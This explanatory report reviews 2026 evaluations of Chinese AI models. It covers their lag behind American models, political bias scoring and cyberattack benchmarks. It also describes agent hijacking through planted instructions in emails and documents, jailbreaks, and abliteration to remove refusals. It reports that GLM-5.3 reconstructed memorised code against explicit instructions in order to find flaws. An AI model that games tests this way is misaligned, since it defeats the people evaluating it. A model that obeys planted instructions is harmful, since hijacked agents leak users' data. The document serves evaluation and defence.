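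The choice of reference model explains why others report far larger savings. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says Chinese models sell on OpenRouter at prices up to 17 times lower than comparable American ones. Such ratios compare list prices per token, whereas CAISI compared the cost of finished tasks, using the cheapest kind of American model that could do the same work. A firm that now pays for GPT-5.5 and finds V4 Pro good enough would save much more than 53 percent on many jobs, while one that has already moved to GPT-5.4 mini might save nothing.

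### Disputes over the method

Independent laboratories can't repeat the PortBench test on which V4 Pro scored 44 percent, even with the same weights, because CAISI has not released the tasks. It has promised a fuller account of the test. ARC-AGI-2 results are easier to check because an organisation outside the government holds the questions and can run models on them itself. CAISI's July report gives V4 Pro's PortBench score a standard error of more than five points, so the 16-point gap to Opus 4.6 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

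CAISI could also have picked tests that favour American models. It says it committed to the full set of benchmarks before seeing the results. That is the right safeguard, and the table partly supports the claim, since it includes four tests on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6. But CAISI does not say where it recorded the commitment, so readers have to take its word for it. The commitment also did not cover the choice of benchmarks for every chart. One chart shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside others from CAISI's suite, and the caption describes the second group as those on which V4 lags. On its own, that chart gives a worse impression of the model than the full table does.

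The estimated lag also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave each of the five domains (cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) equal weight in the fit, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain, which keeps a benchmark with hundreds of questions from outweighing one with thirty. But a single set of abstract puzzles could then count for as much as three mathematics competitions. In practice it may count for more, because nearly all the models now solve nearly all the competition problems, and tasks that every model solves contribute little to the estimate of which is best. No weighting is neutral, because the lag varies by task. A laboratory that wants help with chemistry would find V4 Pro hardly behind, while a company that wants to convert old software would find it far behind.

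*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that IRT's standard estimation methods come from human testing, where the data look quite different. An exam board has thousands of students and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas CAISI has 35 models and far more tasks, and many of the models are successive versions from the same few companies. The 1PL model also assumes a single underlying ability, so an AI model that is better at mathematics should be better at hacking too, but V4 Pro's results fit that assumption poorly. Neither the May nor the July report explains how CAISI fed PortBench's partial marks into a formula built for right and wrong answers.

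The alternative is usually a plain average, which also rests on assumptions but leaves them unstated. With CAISI's written formula, critics can at least see what to dispute. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST publication, argue for explicit statistical models in AI testing because these quantify uncertainty better and can show how difficult each item is. On that view, the 1PL model's faults are a reason to publish the data and try a better model.

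Public leaderboards show a narrower gap for the same models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks open-weight releases, compares each one with the first closed model to reach the same score on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It matches V4 Pro to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and puts the lag at 2.2 months, the smallest it has recorded, and GLM-5.2's at 3.4 months. The Decoder noted that the gap between the two countries had stayed roughly constant on this index, whereas CAISI's chart showed it growing.

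CAISI in effect gives such figures the same answer it gave DeepSeek, that public tests overstate the ability of models whose developers have prepared for them. This is a fair point and probably explains part of the difference. It does not show that the true lag is eight months, because a suite with other hard, private tests might have produced an estimate of five or ten.

### Estimates from later in 2026

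CAISI has not published an estimate of the overall lag for the Chinese models that followed GLM-5.2. The UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 and CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 cover only hacking. The available estimates of the lag in general ability in late 2026 come from private groups.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models. He measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

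The choice of date can change this figure a good deal. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 by early December only because 29 days had passed. Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, as *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that day, and using this date gives a lag of 52 days. The release of the weights is the right date for judging what criminals can download, while the earlier date is better for comparing the skill of the two countries' laboratories. The date each laboratory finished its model in private would be better still for that comparison, but outsiders rarely learn it.

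Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. The firm's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from one version to the next. Willison reported a score of 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, three points behind the leader. By December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), the same model scored 46 or 47, and the leaders were 11 or 12 points ahead. The model had not got worse, but new competitors had appeared and the tests had presumably become harder, so the two scores can't be meaningfully compared.

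The same tests can't be used for years, because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore divided the history into eras and judged an open model from 2023 by four benchmarks that mattered at the time. CAISI includes both old and new benchmarks in its fit, so that models tested on both can link the two ends of the scale.

Epoch AI, a research group that compiles its own index from many benchmarks, compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. It found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in its earlier estimate. The lag of a single model is much harder to estimate. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, which is between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi K2.6 is eight months behind if it is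 matched to GPT-5, but five if it is matched to Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes both of those models and GPT-5.5.

| Source | Model | Compared with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
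| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight models since January 2026 | best closed models | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

The two pairs of rows for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are the most useful because each pair covers the same model and differs mainly in the tests used. CAISI's figure is nearly four times the public index's for V4 Pro and less than twice the index's for GLM-5.2. Other published figures fall in the same broad range. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and Huxiu's translation gives the think tank's estimate as three to twelve months.

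Some reports instead express the gap as a percentage, which is even less informative. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three points on OTIS-AIME and by 34 on PortBench, in the same month and the same report. A small percentage may mean the models are equally good or the test is too easy to separate them.

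The lag between countries also differs from the lag between open and closed models, since American companies publish weights too. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Two days later, Raschka scored it at 323 and put it 177 days behind the closed frontier, so the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

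## Testing resistance to misuse and hijacking, and political bias

A company that accepts a lag of a few months in return for a cheaper model also needs to know whether an outsider could hijack that model. CAISI tested for this in its first DeepSeek report and again in its GLM-5.2 report. In both, it also measured how readily the models help people who openly intend harm. Its two 2025 reports also covered how closely the models' answers match the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

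### Agent hijacking

An AI agent that reads a user's email will eventually read a message from an attacker. The attacker can hijack the agent through the text it reads, without the user's password. CAISI lists emails, websites and code repositories as possible routes for this text.

CAISI's private benchmark for hijacking, HijackEval, records whether the agent completes the attacker's task fully or only in part. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used four attacker tasks and three places to hide the attack (emails, calendar entries and documents), which makes 12 combinations. For each model and combination, it tried 31 public attacks on a set of practice scenarios, then measured the success rate of the most effective one on new scenarios. Using the same scenarios for both steps would have overstated the rate, because the best result among 31 attacks is partly due to luck.

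The DeepSeek models did badly in the 2025 hijacking tests. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than agents running leading American models. NIST reported that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details, all inside the simulation. Its announcement gave the ratio without the rates. A buyer should worry much more about a rate of 36 percent against 3 than 6 percent against 0.5, though both are twelvefold differences. One pair of figures suggests the rates were high. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, agents running DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts in one set of tests, compared with none for agents running the leading American model.

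None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. That is a big improvement on DeepSeek's record, but resistance to known attacks is fairly weak evidence of resistance to new ones. CAISI had already seen this with an American model, the upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks that CAISI developed specifically for it succeeded far more often. Because the attacks used on GLM-5.2 were public, Z.ai may also have trained the model to resist them.

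CAISI therefore also used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model. It ran the search five times per model and recorded how the success rate of the best attack found so far changed as the system tried more candidates. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidate attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed-weight ones. The search covered only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack, so it is weak evidence for a ranking. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

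The American models also had their developers' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had none. So the remaining gap isn't evidence that Z.ai trained its model less carefully, and a company that hosts GLM-5.2 could add filters and perhaps close some of it. But open weights also let an attacker practice on a private copy for as long as necessary, then send only the attack that works to a company using the same model. With a closed model, the failed attempts would pass through an account that the developer can watch and ban.

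### Requests for help with hacking and biology

In misuse, the user is the attacker, rather than the victim as in a hijacking, and simply asks the model for help. When CAISI used a common jailbreak in 2025, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Daniel Remler, who formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department, describes some of the requests in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. He writes that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while comparable American models refused nearly all.

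*How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* (2026) reports that researchers working for a Swedish government agency also found Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, easier to jailbreak.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI used its 30 private requests, which cover planning attacks, writing attack code, sabotage and evading common defences. Each one states a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses. For the jailbreak round, CAISI chose the public jailbreak, out of 30, that worked best on each model. It recorded how many responses the grading models judged fully compliant. It also counted how many of the request's relevant keywords appeared in each response, since a model can agree to help and then produce nothing useful.

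GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make the model's responses less detailed, so counting answers alone would often overstate how much an attacker learned.

If a model answered three of the thirty requests, its true answer rate for all requests of that kind could be anywhere from about 3 to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Thirty requests are enough to distinguish a model that refuses nearly everything from one that answers nearly everything, but too few to reliably rank two models that both refuse most requests.

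GLM-5.2 behaved very differently on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test safeguards, where it never refused to work on an attack. The tasks ask for an attack on a known flaw but don't state a criminal purpose, and security staff write such attacks to test their own systems. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive hacking when the request isn't openly malicious. Criminals have no reason to reveal a bad purpose, so the ten exploit tasks are probably a better guide to how GLM-5.2 would respond to them than its refusals on the 30 requests, which make the model look safer than it is.

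The biology test uses the same method with a private set of sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. The American models again had their filters on, including any that their developers had built for particular subjects. CAISI scored compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a wrong answer could score as well as a correct one. The result shows that GLM-5.2 is less cautious about biology than the American models, but not that it could help anyone make a weapon.

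### Why a refusal score is only a lower bound

CAISI calls its misuse results a lower bound because it used only prompts, while anyone who has the weights can also alter the model to remove its refusals, a process often called abliteration. An attacker can get at least as much help as the unaltered model gave in the test, and may be able to get nearly all the help the model is capable of giving. Only one person needs to alter the model, because they can post the altered copy for others to download.

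The caveat about retraining matters most for the models that score well. R1-0528 already answered 94 percent of malicious requests under a jailbreak, so retraining could raise the figure by six points at most. GLM-5.2 refused most such requests, so a determined attacker could raise its rate much further. Ordinary users will notice if an open-weight model goes from answering 94 percent of these requests to 10 percent, but a skilled criminal who can retrain it may not.

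This limit applies to any open-weight model, whatever the developer's nationality. One of the four American models in the 2025 evaluation, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, and anyone can retrain it in the same way. A closed model's score is closer to what an attacker will encounter, since the attacker has to go through the developer's service. That score is still a lower bound, though a tighter one, because somebody may know a better jailbreak than the 30 public ones CAISI tried.

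An honest company can still learn something from refusal scores. If it offers its customers an unaltered GLM-5.2, they will get the model that CAISI tested, including its refusals. Hijacking scores are useful for the same reason, because the company chooses which copy to run and the attacker has to target that copy.

### How CAISI scored political bias

American officials were testing Chinese models for propaganda before the AI Action Plan asked CAISI to publish on it. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters story from July 2025, describes a joint effort by the State and Commerce Departments. Officials asked models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1, standard lists of questions in Chinese and English. They scored whether each model engaged with the question and, if so, how closely its answer followed Beijing's line. A State Department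 official told Reuters that the results might eventually be made public to warn about biased AI tools.

CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. The scoring relies on what CAISI calls narrative flags, which mark the party talking points that an answer might repeat. CAISI defines the resulting "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of talking points with which the model agrees when asked a question from the set. In symbols:

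score = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ / nᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, nᵢ is the number of talking points for question i, and aᵢ is the number of those points the answer agrees with. An answer that agrees with one talking point out of four scores 25 percent. The average doesn't show how the agreement is spread across answers. A model could score 25 percent by including one of four talking points in every answer, or by including all of them in a quarter of its answers and none in the rest. Readers would probably notice the second kind of bias sooner.

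NIST announced that DeepSeek's models had echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models. The absolute rates were low. TechRepublic reported 5 percent for V3.1 in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore at least four times the American rate in Chinese, but about twice the American rate in English.

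The American models' 2 to 3 percent isn't a neutral baseline either. Fortune (2026) described research on Chinese media in language models' training data, including a *Nature* study of CulturaX, an open dataset. The research suggests that China's controls on information may also affect American models, though it doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated them. If American models have absorbed some of the same material, "four times as many" understates how far DeepSeek's answers are from those of an uninfluenced model.

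Someone also had to decide which party statements are inaccurate or misleading, and a rival government isn't a disinterested judge. NIST says CAISI built its private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies. Many of the likely items are matters of record, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Others are disputed, such as claims to islands in the South China Sea, and including them means the test partly measures which side a model's answers favor.

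For the Kimi K2 Thinking report in December 2025, CAISI expanded the set of questions and flags and added Spanish and Arabic. The model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

| CAISI report | Model | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% | 5% |
| September 2025 | American reference models | 2–3% | 2–3% |
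| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | about 26% | 7% |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | about the same as Kimi K2 Thinking | – |

CAISI warns that the scores in the two reports aren't directly comparable. The rise from 12 to 26 percent may come entirely from the new questions.

An alignment score can also miss refusals. A model that declines to discuss Tiananmen Square repeats no talking points, so by CAISI's definition it could score close to zero while being heavily censored. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how often 19 models comply with requests involving harmless political claims and with requests involving claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the harmless requests and 18 percent of those critical of China, the largest drop of any model. DeepSeek V4 Pro's drop was 55 percentage points. Ten of the 19 models showed drops of less than ten points, and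 Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the requests critical of China than with the harmless ones. The critical claims appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents, so a model that blocks them is filtering for political sensitivity rather than falsehood.

A model's answers can also depend on who hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of the mostly Western models used as a baseline, but the answers of a version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On American political questions, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable. CAISI found bias when it ran the weights on its own servers, so the host's instructions or settings may explain the Amazon result. A company that rents the model should test the version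 it will use.

### Remler's claim that alignment is deepening

Remler's claims go further than CAISI's published figures. In *Red Lines* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, he says that ideological alignment with the party "is deepening with every new model". In his August article for Just Security, he attributes the finding to CAISI and extends it to Mandarin, English and other languages.

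CAISI's published results don't support this. Kimi K2 Thinking came out about five months after DeepSeek R1-0528 and scored about the same in Chinese. In December, CAISI also called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, though it had already tested V3.1, a later DeepSeek model. If every new model were more aligned than the last, V3.1 would have ranked above R1-0528. Kimi K2 Thinking's low scores in English, Spanish and Arabic also fit badly with a claim about all languages. CAISI has published no bias scores for the models that followed Kimi K2 Thinking.

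The evidence is better for the first half of 2025. In the memo that Reuters saw, officials wrote that each new version of the Chinese models showed more signs of censorship, which may be the source of Remler's claim. That June, the China Media Project (2025), a research group, reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek. Using data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai, it found that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled version the company had released and often gave template answers like those in state media. Remler may also know of unpublished results, since he saw some of CAISI's testing while at the State Department.

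Later independent tests show large differences between companies and no clear trend. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models out of ten on Taiwan's sovereignty, in Chinese and in English. All six Chinese models failed. DeepSeek R1 got zero in both languages, while its predecessor, DeepSeek Chat, got five in Chinese, which fits the pattern Remler describes. But MiniMax M2, which another Chinese company released months after R1, got five in Chinese and six in English. A ten-point test can't settle whether there is a trend, but these results make the claim about "every new model" doubtful.

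CAISI could check the claim fairly easily. The old weights are still available, so it could run its December questions on V3.1, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and compare the scores on one scale.

### DeepSeek's answers about Estonia and Ukraine

CAISI asked about China, while Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested how DeepSeek handles Estonia's own affairs. It published the test in February 2026 in *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*. The service questioned DeepSeek in Chinese and English and compared some of its answers with those of Western systems.

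DeepSeek was fairly neutral about older events, such as Estonia's return to independence in 1991, and more evasive about recent ones. In 2023 Lu Shaye, then China's ambassador to France, said that former Soviet republics had no effective status under international law. When the service asked about this, DeepSeek often replied that it couldn't answer, while Western systems summarised the interview and the reaction in the Baltic states. DeepSeek's answers also varied by language. It explained in English, but not in Chinese, why Estonia had left 16+1, a Chinese-led forum with central and eastern European countries.

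The service found the distortion most evident on Russia's war against Ukraine. It judged about 80 percent of one answer about the invasion to be official Chinese talking points, although the question hadn't mentioned China. DeepSeek described international concern over the killings in Bucha and then added a paragraph on China's support for peace. When the service asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes there, the model declined to answer. Another answer used "we" when giving China's position, which the service took as a sign that the model was copying official statements.

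These are only examples. The service doesn't give the number of questions, a scoring rule or a count of unobjectionable answers, so its test can't show how common the problem is. It doesn't name the version of DeepSeek, though Remler identifies it as R1. The service warns readers that their questions help to train DeepSeek, which suggests that it tested the company's online product. If so, some of the refusals may have come from filters that a downloaded copy wouldn't have.

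The Central European Institute of Asian Studies asked models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in countries other than China. Its study *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that on politically sensitive subjects, Kimi used Chinese Communist Party messaging about a third of the time and DeepSeek about a quarter of the time. The subject triggered this messaging, whichever country the question was about. So CAISI's low English score for Kimi K2 Thinking on questions about China doesn't show that Kimi models are reliable on the politics of other countries.

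The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* covers models linked to China from ten companies, including models that other developers had built on Chinese ones. None was completely free of official Chinese guidance. In a smaller audit, the non-profit Policy Genome asked six models from different countries seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. The English results partly contradict the Estonian account of DeepSeek in English, and the difference between languages is a reason to test a model in the languages its users speak.

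Political subjects in a prompt may also affect the code a model writes. Remler cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A company could encounter this problem without asking the model about politics.

### The end of political-bias results

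None of CAISI's 2026 reports has a political-bias score. The omission is most surprising in the GLM-5.2 report, because CAISI set out to assess security and safeguards as well as ability. It tested hijacking, jailbreaks and biology but included nothing on censorship.

Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published an August letter in which Ro Khanna calls the change a "refusal to publish" and asks for answers by 1 September 2026. That phrase implies that CAISI has results and is withholding them, but CAISI may have stopped running the test, or its staff may not have had enough time for it. Remler, who wants more testing, thinks CAISI is underfunded even for its current duties.

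Khanna's question about future testing covers both the ability to generate disinformation and propaganda and alignment with party talking points. These need different tests, because CAISI's alignment score measures how a model answers ordinary questions, while a test of propaganda skill would measure how well it helps someone who wants to deceive others. A model could do badly on the alignment test and still be harmless as a propaganda tool.

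The usual argument for withholding a finding is that it could help someone cause harm. This applies somewhat to refusal rates, since a criminal could use them to find the model most likely to comply, but hardly to political bias scores, which would mainly help people choose a model.

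## Measuring the ability to carry out cyberattacks

Hacking is the main subject of the 2026 reports, and most of the published hacking scores come from three tests. CTF-Archive is a set of puzzles, ExploitBench is a set of known flaws that the model must turn into working attacks, and The Last Ones is a simulated company network that the model must attack from end to end.

### What the three tests measure

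In a capture-the-flag problem, the author hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program. A model can normally read the flag only by exploiting the weakness, so software can grade the answer automatically. CAISI built CTF-Archive from 285 difficult problems on a platform that Arizona State University developed. The problems cover many separate skills, but each has a planned solution. Unlike an attacker examining real software, the model knows from the start that there is a weakness to find.

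ExploitBench tests a model on 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model first has to reach the faulty code and crash the engine. It then tries to read and write memory that should be off limits, control which instruction the engine runs next, and finally run any code it chooses. This last stage, called arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker hijack the target. The model is given a patch that shows what was wrong, so a high score is evidence that it can turn a known flaw into an attack, not that it can discover a new one. Turning known flaws into attacks is still useful to criminals because many people install updates late.

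The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network for measuring how far an attacker gets. It has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts each run with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens. Of the three tests, this one depends most on planning over a long period and keeping track of earlier discoveries.

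### Results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The table combines figures from CAISI, from the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, and from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which counted how often the two GLM models achieved code execution.

| Model | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench | Flaws taken to code execution | Average step in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 21.4% or 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 |
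| Kimi K3 | – | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 52.1% or about 61% | 7 of 41 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% | – | – |
| Strongest models, average | – | – | 20 of 41 | 28.5 |

CAISI fitted a separate IRT model to the hacking results and found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. That put GLM-5.2 closer to the American frontier in hacking than in general ability, where CAISI's comparison implied a six-month lag. Opus 4.6 had solved about 46 percent of the CTF-Archive puzzles in CAISI's May tests, seven points more than GLM-5.2, but each score has a standard error of about three points, so the difference could be due to chance.

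The four-month lag measures the age of the model that GLM-5.2 most closely matches, not the gap in ability between GLM-5.2 and the newest models. That gap can be large even when the lag is short, because progress is uneven. Mythos Preview earned more than two and a half times as many ExploitBench marks as GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, and UK AISI counts them among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed.

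Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran. It earned 32 percent of the marks on ExploitBench, all from the stages before code execution, which it never achieved. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15.

A model that never fully exploited V8 could still take over the whole company network in The Last Ones, because its designers put weaknesses in the network for an attacker to find. V8, by contrast, is a heavily studied part of one of the world's most used programs. Breaking into a poorly maintained network often takes persistence and ordinary techniques more than a new browser exploit.

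### Two scores for the same model

CAISI's own report gives GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 21.4 percent, and the joint assessment, published later in July, gives it 24 percent. The difference is less than half a mark out of 16 per task. The likeliest cause is a different way of counting repeated attempts. For GLM-5.3, CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, and the standard error of 0.9 points that it attached to GLM-5.2's 21.4 percent suggests that it made three attempts there too. Three runs of 41 tasks with 16 marks each make 1,968 marks. If each mark were an independent trial, the standard error would be

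√(0.214 × 0.786 / 1,968) = 0.009, or 0.9 points.

The same formula gives the 1.1 points that CAISI reports for each of the three American models. For a single run of GLM-5.2, it would have given 1.6 points. So 21.4 percent is probably the average of three runs, and 24 percent may be the best of three. Neither report confirms this.

The settings may also have caused the change between the American report and the joint report. 日本時事新聞 reported that GLM-5.2's score rose from 17.5 to 21.0 percent when the Japanese institute corrected the settings, which is a larger change.

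If this reconstruction is right, CAISI's margin of error is too narrow for judging how a model would do on other flaws. The test covers only 41 flaws in one program, and the marks for each flaw aren't independent. A model that runs its own code has usually earned most of the lower marks too, and the three attempts at each flaw tend to have similar results.

### How much ten attempts can show

Kimi K3's single success in The Last Ones is compatible with a wide range of abilities. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The usual 95 percent interval leaves out rates so low that one or more successes in ten would happen less than 2.5 percent of the time, and rates so high that one or none would:

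lower limit: 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p is about 0.3 percent

upper limit: (1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, so p is about 45 percent

An attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 3 percent chance of at least one success if the true success rate is at the low end of this range, 0.3 percent. The chance is 65 percent if the rate is 10 percent, and over 99 percent if it is at the high end, 45 percent.

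The sample is large enough for some comparisons. Four closed models had already completed The Last Ones, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts. If Kimi K3 and the model with seven successes were equally good, a gap this large in the American model's favour would occur only about 1 percent of the time. But Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts in UK AISI's spring tests, and the difference between that and Kimi K3's one success is no evidence that GPT-5.5 is better.

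The ExploitBench result is firmer. Kimi K3 achieved code execution in none of the 41 tasks, which puts the upper limit on its success rate, p, at about 9 percent (from (1 − p)⁴¹ = 0.025). It might therefore succeed on up to 9 percent of flaws of this kind, but the strongest models succeeded on about half.

### What the tests leave out

The network in The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, so a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, somebody might notice the attack at step 5 and disconnect the machine. The network also contains a route that its designers built for an attacker to follow. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone gives it access.

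In ExploitBench, the evaluators run V8 by itself, without the rest of the browser. Chrome runs V8 inside a sandbox, a barrier that stops a hijacked part from reaching the rest of the computer. An attacker who runs code in V8 usually needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

The flaws are also public, so a model may have read the patches, expert analyses or even finished attacks during training. The Japanese institute warned that its results can't separate memory from skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which could help it spot what had changed. It kept doing so in separate tests where the instructions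 prohibited it.

Memorised code makes these scores poor evidence that a model can discover new flaws. Memorisation matters less for attacks on unpatched computers, because a memorised exploit works on them as well as a new one.

Some omissions make the models look less dangerous than they are. A real attacker can supply better tools, change the instructions after a failure, or take over when the model gets stuck. UK AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled in The Last Ones because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they lost track of a long plan. If GLM-5.2 had trouble at step 11 because it lost track of the plan, a moderately competent human could help it continue. Japan's institute likewise warned defenders not to treat a failed test as proof that a model lacks an ability.

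### How many months behind

UK AISI estimated in July that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The estimate combines two kinds of test. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as website attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). The institute sorts these tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Eighteen suit a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert.

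GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels, which puts it four months behind them. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 using different tasks, so the four-month figure for GLM-5.2 is fairly well supported.

The seven-month figure comes from a range called The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. V4 Pro did worse there than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for hacking. V4 Pro's lag must therefore be longer than seven months, and the published span of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes the two open models together. UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

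In July, the institute warned that the smaller gap didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. GLM-5.3 was the first serious test of that, and the estimates for it disagree. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the finding to 16 October. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee wrote in November that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer held for cybersecurity.

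The committees' own comparison supports a lag only slightly shorter than six months. They rely on an unnamed American developer's finding, evidently Anthropic's, that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Whether Epoch's figure of six to seven months agrees with this finding depends on the starting date. It contradicts the finding if counted back from the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out, because that leads to around February, when Opus 4.6 was new. It largely agrees if counted back from 16 October, which leads to March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared.

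### GLM-5.3

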